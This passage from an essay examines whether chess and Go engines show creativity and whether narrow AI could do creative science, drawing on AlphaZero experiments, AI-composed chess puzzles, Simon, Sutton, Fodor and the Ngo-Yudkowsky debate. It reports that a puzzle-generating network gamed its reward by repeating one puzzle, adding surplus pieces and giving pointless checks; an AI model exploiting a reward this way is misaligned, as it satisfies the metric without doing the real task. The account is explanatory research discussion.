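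On a set of 53 Penrose positions and fortresses, AlphaZero got 3.64% right, even with a million simulations per position. The researchers then let it start self-play games from those positions, without giving it the answers, and its score rose to 96.23%. When it practised on one Penrose position and was tested on another, it scored only 11.76%. The network could learn the answers, but ordinary self-play had given it too little experience of such positions.

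Zahavy and colleagues suspected that a single player settles on one good way of playing and neglects the rest, so they trained a team of ten. All ten players shared one network, with an extra input that selects the player. Nine earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the tenth was trained only to win. The team played no more training games in total than a single AlphaZero. On each puzzle, the players searched separately, and a fixed rule chose one answer, roughly that of the player with the highest estimate of its own chances.

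With the full team and 100 million simulations per position, this method solved about 9% more puzzles than the team's main player on a set of 200 that computer-chess enthusiasts collected. On the Penrose set it made no clear difference, though the team solved two notoriously hard positions. Scores were higher still when the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer, so the team often produced a right answer that the rule didn't pick. In games from 74 set openings, choosing the best player for each opening made the team 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero.

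### Chess puzzles composed by AI

Solvers want a chess puzzle to have a single solution that is hard to see and satisfying to find. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) tried to train a network to compose such puzzles. They first trained it to imitate puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site, then trained it further by rewarding it with a point for each legal position that had only one good move and was counter-intuitive. They measured counter-intuitiveness mainly by how deep Stockfish had to search before it found the move, and tuned the measure on examples that people had picked.

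The share of generated positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% of Lichess puzzles. But the network also learned to score without being creative. It repeated one successful puzzle over and over, added surplus queens and knights, and gave the defender pointless checks that made Stockfish take longer to find the solution. The researchers had to add rules to reward variety and keep the positions realistic.

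Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing each puzzle's source.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, chosen by people for a booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| AI-generated, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
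| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The booklet's lead over the books in creativity is much smaller than the spread of the ratings, so the two are about equal. Experienced players also helped the booklet by picking its puzzles from the network's highest-scoring output. The puzzles that a program picked did worse than those in the books, but better than the Lichess puzzles the network had learned from.

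Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that three well-known chess authors also reviewed the booklet. All three admired a position in which White leaves both rooks open to capture and then, instead of attacking at once, moves the queen back to the corner. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler picked out another that combined two known themes, promoting a pawn to a knight and smothering a king behind its own pieces, in a way he didn't think he had seen before. But the reviewers found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and grandmaster Jonathan Levitt judged the endgame compositions not yet good enough to win prizes. The three reviewers rarely agreed on which puzzles were best.

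Later work shows how closely these networks follow their reward. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that composes puzzles on requested themes. Training it by reward raised the share of positions with a single solution and the right themes from 22% to 42%, but the share of single-solution positions that were counter-intuitive fell from 0.93% to 0.36%.

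### Is it only search?

Critics often object that these programs only search, and that finding a good move people missed by checking enough moves is not creating it. The objection fits Deep Blue best. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016), Nielsen describes Deep Blue as searching for the best value of a function that mostly expressed existing chess knowledge, in more than 8,000 separate factors. AlphaGo also searches, but it learned the function that guides its search, and Nielsen thinks this function captures something close to a good player's intuition. He also warns that "intuition" covers many different abilities, so success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the others.

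Even Deep Blue could look creative. In the second game of the 1997 match, it built a positional advantage and then shut down all of Kasparov's counterplay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019), Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years. An expert's surprise is therefore poor evidence of how a program found its move.

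Human insight may also be search followed by selection. On one explanation, the raven tries out sequences of actions in its head and keeps the one that works. Budd and Scarfe, who doubt that current AI is very creative, say that people in complex fields generate many candidates and use their taste to choose among them. If so, "only search" describes a composer or a chemist as well as AlphaGo, and calling something "only search" doesn't distinguish creative from uncreative thinking. The results of Zahavy and colleagues are consistent with this, since a wider range of candidates and a rule for choosing among them were enough to solve more puzzles.

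The reply that people also search depends on an unsettled theory of insight, and it does not explain a large difference in efficiency. Budd and Scarfe note that AlphaZero examines thousands of times more positions than a grandmaster. Even if people are searching too, they evidently have better ways of deciding what to examine.

### Do engines understand or value what they find?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted by Budd and Scarfe, says that a creative being must be able to understand and judge what it has made. The psychologist Mark Runco adds that the work should express its creator's own motives and intentions, and he calls what AI produces "pseudo-creativity". In *Do submarines swim?*, Carchidi (2022) argues that observers were quick to see human qualities in AlphaGo because they had never worked out what makes human intelligence distinctive.

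There is some evidence of understanding. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Budd and Scarfe reply that this shows only that something in the network varies with the concept. If the test positions never include a two-by-two block of queens, for instance, the method cannot distinguish "in check" from "in check with no block of queens on the board". They also argue that a player who fully understands a winning plan can see why it would fail in a slightly different position. AlphaZero's search never looks at such a position unless it can arise from the current one. The Penrose results are also evidence against understanding, because a player who understood why one of these positions is a draw should be able to recognise another.

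Engines evaluate their moves, but by a single standard that people chose. Nothing in AlphaGo rewarded originality, and its formula for selecting moves even counted against those that people rarely play. The puzzle network was rewarded for surprise, but researchers had defined surprise for it, and it exploited gaps in their definition.

These are good reasons not to call an engine a creative agent in the way a person is. But its discoveries are still real, since the giant crawl works on the board whether or not AlphaGo understood it. Whether a narrow system could make scientific discoveries depends more on the quality of its ideas than on its motives.

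Narrow engines have clearly shown exploratory creativity, one of Boden's three kinds, by finding moves and plans that the best players had missed and could then learn from. They have shown combinational creativity only within a single game, as when AlphaZero combined familiar chess ideas into unfamiliar plans. No chess or Go engine can draw on another field, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. None has shown transformational creativity of its own, although AlphaGo led Go players to transform their theory of the game.

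## What does the success of narrow engines show about creative reasoning?

The argument that narrow systems could do creative science, because chess and Go engines already play creatively, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts thought that only something close to a general intelligence could beat the best human players.
2. Narrow systems beat them.
3. Scientific problems, like games, are searches for high-scoring answers.
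4. So creative science may not need general intelligence either.

The inference from games to science is inductive and doesn't prove its conclusion. It assumes that experts were wrong about games, that they may be making the same mistake about science, and that games and science are alike in the relevant way.

### What experts expected

Many early AI researchers hoped that chess would lead them to the essence of intelligence. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts that they expected what they learned from chess and similar intellectual tasks to help explain vision and language later. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of the field, wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov went further and said that a computer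 able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he thought impossible.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be a "program of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to this prediction after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue lost, but it was already stronger than almost any human. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* calls the prediction "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?", or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

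Other experts had never expected chess to need general intelligence. Davis recalls that Hofstadter's prediction seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. The philosopher John Searle, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, called chess mathematically trivial because both players have complete information and every position has a best move. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He was wrong by three decades, and he told the newspaper he had also wrongly expected selective thinking to matter more than brute force.

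Some people then turned to Go. David Fotland, who wrote one of the few commercial Go programs, said that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would. ChessBase's *Forget chess* quotes him but describes brute-force calculation as far more likely to succeed first, as it had in chess. Neither forecast was quite right, because AlphaGo learned to judge positions in a way that resembles intuition but acquired no other part of human thinking.

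The first premise is therefore true of several prominent people, though not of the whole field.

### Two ways to revise a failed prediction

Hofstadter changed his mind twice, in different directions. In 1996 he lowered his opinion of chess. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told a newspaper, adding that a machine can play chess without thinking deeply, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. In his book he had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature, but he now ranked it below them because he thought they required a soul.

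By 2023, language models were answering difficult questions and writing poetry, and this time Hofstadter raised his opinion of the machines. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had thought when he wrote his books.

When a machine does something that people thought required general intelligence, the task may require less of it than they thought, or the machine may have more. Deep Blue clearly fits the first explanation. A language model that can discuss both chess and poetry fits the second at least partly, so its success is not evidence that narrow systems are enough for creative reasoning.

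Some AI researchers complain that critics shift their standards whenever a machine succeeds. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who said after each success that what the machine did wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses an intelligent process with its product. Building a chess program takes intelligence, but that intelligence belongs to the engineers, and the finished program need not have any.

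Deep Blue's speed doubled between the 1996 and 1997 matches. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) reports that the program had only four or five moves left to consider at each step after discarding the rest. At that rate, doubling the speed lets the program search at most half a move further ahead, since log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Yet grandmasters saw a clear change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata attribute most of the improvement to better chess knowledge, including the ability to value a bishop differently in different pawn formations. The IBM team had worked on this knowledge with grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

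Deep Blue was a narrow system, but people with general intelligence put a lot of work into it. AlphaZero is a better example for the argument because nobody taught it chess strategy, although people still chose the game and supplied the rules.

### Is science also a search?

The third premise has a long history in psychology, and Simon was its main defender. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argues that a theory of problem-solving is enough to explain scientific discovery. In his view, scientists, chess players, doctors and architects all use heuristic search, trying out possibilities using rules of thumb. Scientists search among theories, experiments, problems, instruments and ways of representing a phenomenon. Simon thought that "insight" was just recognition and that the word "genius" was unnecessary.

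His evidence came from computer programs that reproduced historical discoveries. BACON searched data for numerical laws. KEKADA simulated the research strategy of Hans Krebs, who discovered how the body makes urea. When a result differed from its prediction, KEKADA looked for an explanation. These programs started with roughly the same information as the original scientists, but their programmers already knew the answers and could choose data and rules of thumb that led to them.

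Simon also described one of his own discoveries as a search. In a long text, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. Simon looked for a formula that would produce these fractions and found

$$f(i) = \frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

where i is the number of times a word occurs. He then looked for a process that could explain the formula. The fractions reminded him of the beta function, a mathematical function that often appears in problems about probability. He pictured a book growing one word at a time. Whenever a word that has already occurred k times is used again, it leaves the group of words with k occurrences and joins the group with k + 1. If the proportions are to stay stable, words must enter each group as fast as they leave it, and Simon built his explanation on this balance.

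Finding the formula was a narrow search, and a simple program could do it once someone had typed in the three fractions. The rest of the work drew on several fields. Simon had read in a book on mathematical biology that the number of species in each genus followed a similar pattern. He knew that city populations did too, and this suggested to him that the explanation had to lie in probability, since words, beetles and cities have little else in common. Scientists and chess players may well use the same process, as Simon says, but this example suggests that scientists apply it to much more varied knowledge.

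Critics often reply that a game is a well-structured problem, with definite rules and a definite goal, while science is full of ill-structured ones. Simon (1973) denies any real boundary between the two and sees no reason to think ill-structured problems require unknown kinds of problem-solving. If he is right, Go and chemistry differ only in degree. That difference could still be large enough to put chemistry out of reach of a system limited to one field.

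### Sutton's account of discovery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a more recent version of the idea that discovery is search. In a June 2026 talk, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divided discovery into variation (producing different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping the ones that work). He finds the same steps in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning.

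AlphaGo fits this description closely. Its search tries a variety of moves, its value network evaluates the resulting positions, and the search returns to the moves that did well. Self-play then changes the network to retain what worked. As Sutton pointed out, a model trained only to imitate its data can produce variety, but it has no way to tell which of its new ideas are good.

Most current language models have also had reinforcement training, so this favours Go engines over them less than it seems to at first. In a typical set-up, the model writes many answers to a problem (variation), a checker marks them (evaluation), and the training makes the successful ones more likely (retention). Sutton accepts that such additions make a difference. He criticises models that do not evaluate their output while running, and his examples of systems capable of true discovery include AlphaGo, AlphaZero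 and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a broad language model.

He also includes AlphaFold, which fits less well. It learned mainly by matching known protein structures, and it does not test its predictions against nature. If AlphaFold makes discoveries, either evaluation can take place during training or the biologists who check its predictions are part of the process.

Sutton's three steps separate systems that test their ideas from systems that don't, and both groups could include narrow and broad systems. His account supports the premise that science is a kind of search, but it leaves open how much a system must know to evaluate its ideas. Counting the territory is enough in Go, but a scientific result may be valuable because it solves a problem in another field, and a system that knows nothing of that field would discard it. As Sutton puts it, "The novelty flickers into existence,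 but if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away." The Decoder notes that nobody yet knows how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests.

### Ngo's trend

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about the future of AI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo extended the argument from games to intellectual work in general. He began by observing that systems much less general than people had expected had solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding. He expected the trend to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and "many types of scientific research".

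Ngo explains the trend by placing memorising patterns and general intelligence on one continuum. To store more patterns, a system has to find what they have in common, so it starts to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of the world. Ngo sees a similar progression from less to more intelligent animals. He admits that he adopted this view only after seeing what the GPT language models could do, so their success is weaker evidence for it than if he had predicted it.

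Although humans do science and chimpanzees do none, Ngo thinks it unlikely that science requires a sharp change in how a mind works, because the two species have very similar brains and diverged too recently for a major redesign. He thinks chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence, but that evolution never directed it towards technology because they had no culture in which discoveries could accumulate. Human culture made technological skills far more useful. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo does not expect them to make a similar sudden jump later.

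Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, accepted part of the forecast. He could easily imagine an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis but could not transform the world, though he thought designing molecular machines was a different order of problem.

Ngo predicted that the systems doing science would be less general than people had expected, which is a weaker claim than that narrow systems would do it. On his continuum, a system that has learned enough patterns to do research in many fields is far from AlphaGo. In a later online discussion of the debate, one participant said that an AI capable of a lot of groundbreaking science would not be narrow by current standards. This person hoped instead for a system with a strong comparative advantage in science, one much better at research than at, say, gaining power. Such a system could have uneven abilities and still be very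 broad.

### Are humans specialised too?

Goldfeder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and their colleagues defend narrow systems by disputing that human scientists are general. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with a modern engine, which is no longer particularly hard to write, and that he seems good only because other people are worse. They conclude that human abilities cluster around the tasks that mattered in our evolution, such as moving around and recognising objects, and that we mistake this cluster for generality because we can't see what lies outside it.

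Their case for specialised AI starts from biology. A generalist animal has traits that suit several environments but seldom the best combination for any one of them. Neural networks can have a similar problem, "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a network worse at another. Some large models reduce the problem by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. In their view, this is specialisation inside an apparently general system.

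Their mathematical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns searches through a fixed, finite set of candidates, each with a score. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂ that never try the same candidate twice,

$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f,a_1) = \sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f,a_2)$$

Here f is one way of assigning scores to the candidates, and the sum covers every possible f. The y's are the scores of the first m candidates the method tries. Averaged over all assignments, every method has the same chance of producing any given series of scores, so no method does better than another, or better than picking at random.

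Suppose, for example, that there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are eight possible assignments of scores. A method that tries any two candidates, in any order, finds one that scores 1 in six of the eight assignments. If A and B are so similar that they always have the same score, only four assignments are possible. Trying A and B then finds a candidate that scores 1 in two of the four, while trying A and C finds one in three of the four, so a method that uses the similarity does better.

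Real problems are like the second case. Similar molecules tend to behave similarly, and a small change to a good design often gives another good design. The theorem gives these orderly problems no more weight than the far more numerous ones whose scores follow no pattern. A broad system could therefore do well on every problem scientists care about and do worse only on patternless problems that nobody needs to solve. Science doesn't need a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, which is what the theorem rules out.

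Goldfeder and colleagues treat the theorem as another form of their argument that limited resources favour specialists. But that argument is separate, and it assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the others. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Physics, chemistry and biology share a great deal, including mathematics, statistics and the behaviour of atoms. Experiments would have to show whether a single system gains more from this overlap than it loses through negative transfer.

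Hassabis objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He argued that brains are extremely general because, like an ideal computer, they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

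Both sides can be right about how broad human abilities are, because they measure breadth against different things. Human abilities cover a tiny part of all possible problems but a very large part of the problems that people have found worth studying. Only the second comparison matters for whether science needs breadth. Carlsen's weakness relative to an engine shows that humans are limited in how well they can play chess. It doesn't show that their range is narrow, since Carlsen can also read a chemistry paper.

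The goal of Goldfeder and colleagues is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", rather than many systems like Deep Blue. Such an AI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. It would be specialised at any given moment, but it could learn a wider range of tasks than a person can.

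### How far the inference goes

If move 37 was creative, AlphaGo is a counterexample to the claim that all creative problem-solving needs general intelligence. It does not refute the narrower claim that science needs general intelligence, because a narrow system's success at Go does not show that one could succeed at science.

The engines' success could still make it less likely that science needs a general mind, but how much less depends on why someone believed it did. Some people might believe it because they think science needs intuition and only general minds have intuition. AlphaGo seriously weakens that argument, since it acquired something that works like intuition from Go alone. Others might believe it because scientists, unlike Go players, aren't given the rules. People with this view would have expected narrow systems to succeed at Go, so that success gives them no reason to change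 their minds.

Researchers also chose these games partly because they were easy to define and score, so the games are not a random sample of difficult problems. Chollet suggests that AI has succeeded at narrow tasks because only there could people state the goal precisely enough and measure progress towards it. Repeated victories on such tasks, even ones that surprised many experts, are weak evidence about tasks that lack those features.

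Expert predictions have also failed in the other direction. Early researchers hoped that progress on chess would carry over to vision and language, but it mostly didn't. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier. People are evidently poor judges of what a task requires, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain either way about whether science needs general intelligence.

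Kasparov's list from 1989 supports this caution. A narrow machine beat him at chess eight years later, but Hoekenga observed in 2007 that no computer could yet do anything else on the list. Language models, which are among the broadest systems anyone has built, eventually learned to discuss history and literature and to write plays of a sort. The list as a whole shows no trend towards narrow solutions, although chess alone would suggest one.

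Davis drew a similar distinction in 1996. He thought Hofstadter had been wrong about chess but right that a reasoner gains enormously from being able to step outside a problem and view it from a higher level. Kasparov had won that year's match by working out what kind of opponent he faced and where it was weak. Davis expected later machines to overcome this advantage in chess, as Deep Blue did the following year, but he still thought this ability would make a reasoner far more creative and adaptable.

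Protein folding is the only item on Ngo's list from natural science, so it is the list's best evidence for the argument. A narrow system made dramatic progress on it even though the problem has no opponent and no rulebook. But it did have a clear measure of success, because anyone could compare a prediction with the protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining in the laboratory.

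## Why might science need generality when a board game does not?

Everything a Go player needs to know about a position is on the board or in the record of earlier moves, but scientists have no guarantee that their data and theories contain everything they need. In 2011, physicists in Italy measured particles called neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. After months of checking, they traced the result mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. A system limited to particle physics could not have proposed that explanation, because theories of neutrinos don't cover cables.

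Several arguments for generality start from the difference between science and board games. Some are reasons to think that a scientist needs broad knowledge, while others are reasons to think that a system trained to do science would develop broad abilities whether or not it needed them.

### Any fact may matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that parts of the mind are modules, or specialised systems that work largely on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of modules from Fodor's 1983 book, and two of them describe a Go engine well. A module deals with only one kind of subject matter, and it can't use information from elsewhere in the mind. A visual illusion, for instance, persists even when we know it's an illusion.

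Fodor argued in the same book that modules could not do science, partly because any established fact may bear on any hypothesis. He wrote that botany could constrain astronomy if people could think of a way to connect them. Researchers have since connected them through tree rings. In 2012, Japanese researchers reported a sudden rise in radioactive carbon in rings from 774 and 775, and most researchers now think a huge burst of particles from the Sun caused it.

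Fodor's other reason was that support for a hypothesis depends on everything else scientists believe, including how simple and consistent the whole set of beliefs is. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he concluded that no existing kind of computer model could explain how people judge this support. The computers he had in mind apply rules to a few symbols at a time, whereas consistency is a property of the whole set. Checking every combination is hopeless, since even 100 beliefs, each true or false, have 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations. If Fodor was right, this problem is at least as serious for a broad AI as for a narrow one, because a broad AI has more beliefs to reconcile.

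The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), objected that Fodor had compared computers with the scientific community instead of a single mind. A scientific conclusion is the work of thousands of people over centuries, who pool their results and correct one another's mistakes. A single mind achieves much less, and Pinker doubts that a typical person working alone would ever realise that metals need not be solid. When people have to weigh everything they know, as in choosing an investment, they often rely on rough cues, such as a brother-in-law's advice, and often get it wrong.

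Pinker also described a kind of program that can make a large set of beliefs more consistent without examining every combination. In a constraint network, links connect beliefs that support or contradict each other. One common version changes one belief at a time, whenever the change would raise the total

$$H = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, a_i a_j$$

Here a is +1 for an accepted belief and −1 for a rejected one. The weight w is positive if two beliefs support each other and negative if they conflict. The program uses only the beliefs linked to a given belief to decide whether to change it, yet every change makes the whole set more consistent. The program can still get stuck on a set that isn't the best one but that no single change would improve, somewhat as chemists did with phlogiston.

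The links can also carry an idea from one subject to another. In Pinker's example, liquid mercury brings liquid water to mind, and since water is liquid only at certain temperatures, this suggests that the same may be true of a metal. Specialised knowledge also helps by ruling out pointless lines of thought. People predict what a person will do from that person's wants, but they predict what a rock will do from its size and shape, without considering what it wants. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke also tries to show how a mind made of specialised modules could infer the best explanation.

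These replies defend computers against Fodor, but most of them give little support to the case for narrow systems. Pinker describes a mind with specialised parts, but together those parts cover rocks, plants, people and machines. A network can apply an idea about water to mercury only if it represents both. Pinker's point about scientific communities is more promising for narrow systems, because it suggests that no single member has to know everything. But human specialists share a language and much everyday knowledge, so a particle physicist can understand an engineer who says that a cable is loose. AlphaGo can process only information about Go, so it could not use a message like that.

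### Choosing what to model

Rob Bensinger makes a related argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He points out that AlphaGo's hypotheses are all sequences of board positions, whereas a scientist's are about the physical world, which is too complex to simulate in full. This argument doesn't depend on the essay's claims about the dangers of AI.

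A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so 361 × log₂ 3, or about 572 bits, are enough to describe the stones completely. A drop of water contains more than 10^21 molecules. Nobody can follow them all, so scientists describe the drop more coarsely, and the right description depends on the question. A chemist studying why salt dissolves in the drop may need to think about individual molecules, while a meteorologist studying how fast it falls can ignore them and use the drop's size and the density of the air.

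Bensinger argues that a reasoner has to choose the right level of detail for each question and the aspects that matter at that level. It must then spend nearly all its effort on the few considerations that bear on the answer, or it will get lost in minor details. Because scientific problems vary so much, the rules of thumb behind these choices must be general. AlphaGo also has to be selective, because it can examine only a tiny part of its search space, but its rules of thumb can all be specific to Go.

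He concedes that the AI need not solve all these problems, since its programmers may solve some of them. AlphaFold has achieved a lot this way. Its designers chose the level of detail in advance, so the program does not have to determine whether another description would be better. This works as long as the designers' choice suits the question. Suppose a drug fits its target protein perfectly but fails in patients because the liver breaks it down too quickly. A system that models only the shapes of proteins could not discover this cause.

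Bensinger also accepts that a narrow system could in principle match good human scientists throughout one hard science, though he expects general systems to do so first. He thinks mastering every science at once is worth more than the combined value of mastering each one separately, because an insight in one field can lead to dozens in others.

### What separates science from proving theorems

In the opening session of their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might become very good at proving theorems without soon becoming dangerous in other ways. Ngo asked whether the same could be true of an AI that solved scientific problems. Yudkowsky thought this would be considerably harder for science, and they identified three differences.

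Ngo guessed that one reason is that people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. An AI that has to convince people needs some idea of what they will understand, and no Go engine has that. A team of researchers had to turn AlphaZero's ideas into lessons for grandmasters. But some scientific answers don't depend on human understanding. For example, laboratory measurements can confirm a predicted protein structure even if nobody knows how the program arrived at it. Human understanding matters most for new theories and concepts, which people have to grasp before they can use or test them.

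Ngo also suggested that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky preferred to say that it involves forming hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model the world, which a theorem-prover doesn't need to do.

Yudkowsky then added the design of experiments, which he described as a search for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. One standard way to compare possible experiments is by the information each is expected to provide:

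$$I(e) = H(h) - \sum_o P(o \mid e)\, H(h \mid o, e)$$

H(h) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which hypothesis h is true. H(h | o, e) is the uncertainty that remains if experiment e has outcome o, and P(o | e) is the probability of that outcome.

Lavoisier's work on why metals gain weight when heated is an example. Suppose he thought the extra weight was equally likely to have come from the air or, as Robert Boyle had believed, from the fire. His uncertainty was then one bit. He would learn nothing by heating the metal in an open dish, because both explanations predict a heavier metal. But he could seal the metal in a glass vessel with some air and weigh the whole vessel before and after heating. The total would stay the same if the metal had taken up air from inside the vessel, and rise if something had come in from the fire. This experiment, which Lavoisier carried out in 1774, would give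 him one full bit of information.

A narrow system could do this calculation for a fixed list of hypotheses and experiments. AlphaGo does something loosely similar when its exploration bonus directs the search towards moves it has rarely tried. But the formula only ranks experiments that someone has already thought of. To think of the sealed-vessel experiment, a chemist had to know that air has weight, that glass keeps it in, and that particles of fire, if they existed, might pass through the glass.

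### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky also argued that abilities are more closely connected than they look. For example, it would be very hard to train a system that drives red cars well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because training would find almost the same patterns for both colours. He suspects that mathematics, science and influencing other people are related in a similar way. Humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so they must design cars with abilities that evolved for something else. He thinks they prove theorems by reusing the reasoning their ancestors applied to chipping handaxes and dealing with one another.

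Yudkowsky claims that other abilities come with scientific ability, not that science requires them. As he said, an AI that drives red cars never has to drive a blue one to do so. If he is right, a system trained only on chemistry might do creative science but also acquire much wider abilities, so it would not be narrow.

Go engines look like a counterexample, because AlphaGo can't handle the bonus for corners in Tibetan Go, and that rule change is much more superficial than the difference between chemistry and politics. Yudkowsky could answer that a Go engine memorises shallow patterns, while human reasoning uses deep ones. He and Ngo agreed on a rough test for whether a system's patterns are shallow, which is whether it fails on a case slightly outside its training data. As an example, Yudkowsky wanted to say that a language model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find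 the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, but he acknowledged that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that those two abilities were close together.

Both men thought that ignorance could bias people's judgement of how separate skills are. Yudkowsky warned that people who don't know what goes into proving a theorem will think the skill is more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo replied that people who don't know how various human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. The comparison with cars can't show which mistake people are making about science, because it depends on the abilities being nearly the same.

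### What a shallow system might manage

Yudkowsky accepted that a shallow AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, which helps the case for narrow systems. His example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. The AI would learn a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns through self-play, guided by a search like AlphaZero's. A large memory and a deep search might then make up for its lack of understanding. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this would work, but he couldn't rule it out. AI has since proved several well-known conjectures, so the remaining question about mathematics is what kind of AI such proofs require.

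Formal mathematics is also the part of research most like Go. The legal steps are fixed, and a proof checker can check whether the AI's proof is correct. Yudkowsky's concession therefore extends what the engines showed a little beyond games, but not as far as chemistry. Ngo had in mind a more ambitious AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understood nothing else.

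Yudkowsky's other concession was that an AI would be doing something a real step down from full science if it only analysed results from a particle collider it had neither built nor run, because it would not have to plan how to act on the world. Some great discoveries were made in much this way. Johannes Kepler worked out how the planets move largely from Tycho Brahe's observations. But a collider's detectors can't save a record of every collision, so physicists decide beforehand which kinds to keep, and an AI that starts from the saved data depends on their judgement of what is relevant.

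Yudkowsky described a system that falls between passive analysis and full science. It reasons about causes and effects in a single preprogrammed domain, using machinery separate from the rest of its thinking. A laboratory robot that chooses its next chemical reaction from a fixed list would fit. He set such cases aside because he was looking for an AI powerful enough to prevent a global catastrophe, and he couldn't see how analysing collider data would do that. Anyone asking only whether a narrow system could make original discoveries has no reason to exclude these cases.

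### How much of the world does a scientist have to model?

In reply to Yudkowsky's requirements, Ngo said that modelling the world comes in degrees, ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people moving around in physical bodies. He thought an AI scientist's training data could be closer to a file of collider data than to the sights and sounds that a person takes in, though he didn't claim that anyone could train one on such files alone. Acting on the world also comes in degrees, and Ngo thought good science required far less of it than running a company.

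Yudkowsky answered that the amount of work matters less than the abilities needed to do any of it. Asking someone in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking for a huge number, because the hard part is being able to make one at all.

Ngo thought that an AI could have even these underlying abilities only to a small extent, depending on its training. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the results but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky pointed out that abilities can extend beyond the training data. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a factor of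 ten, but said that a factor of a hundred would surprise him a little.

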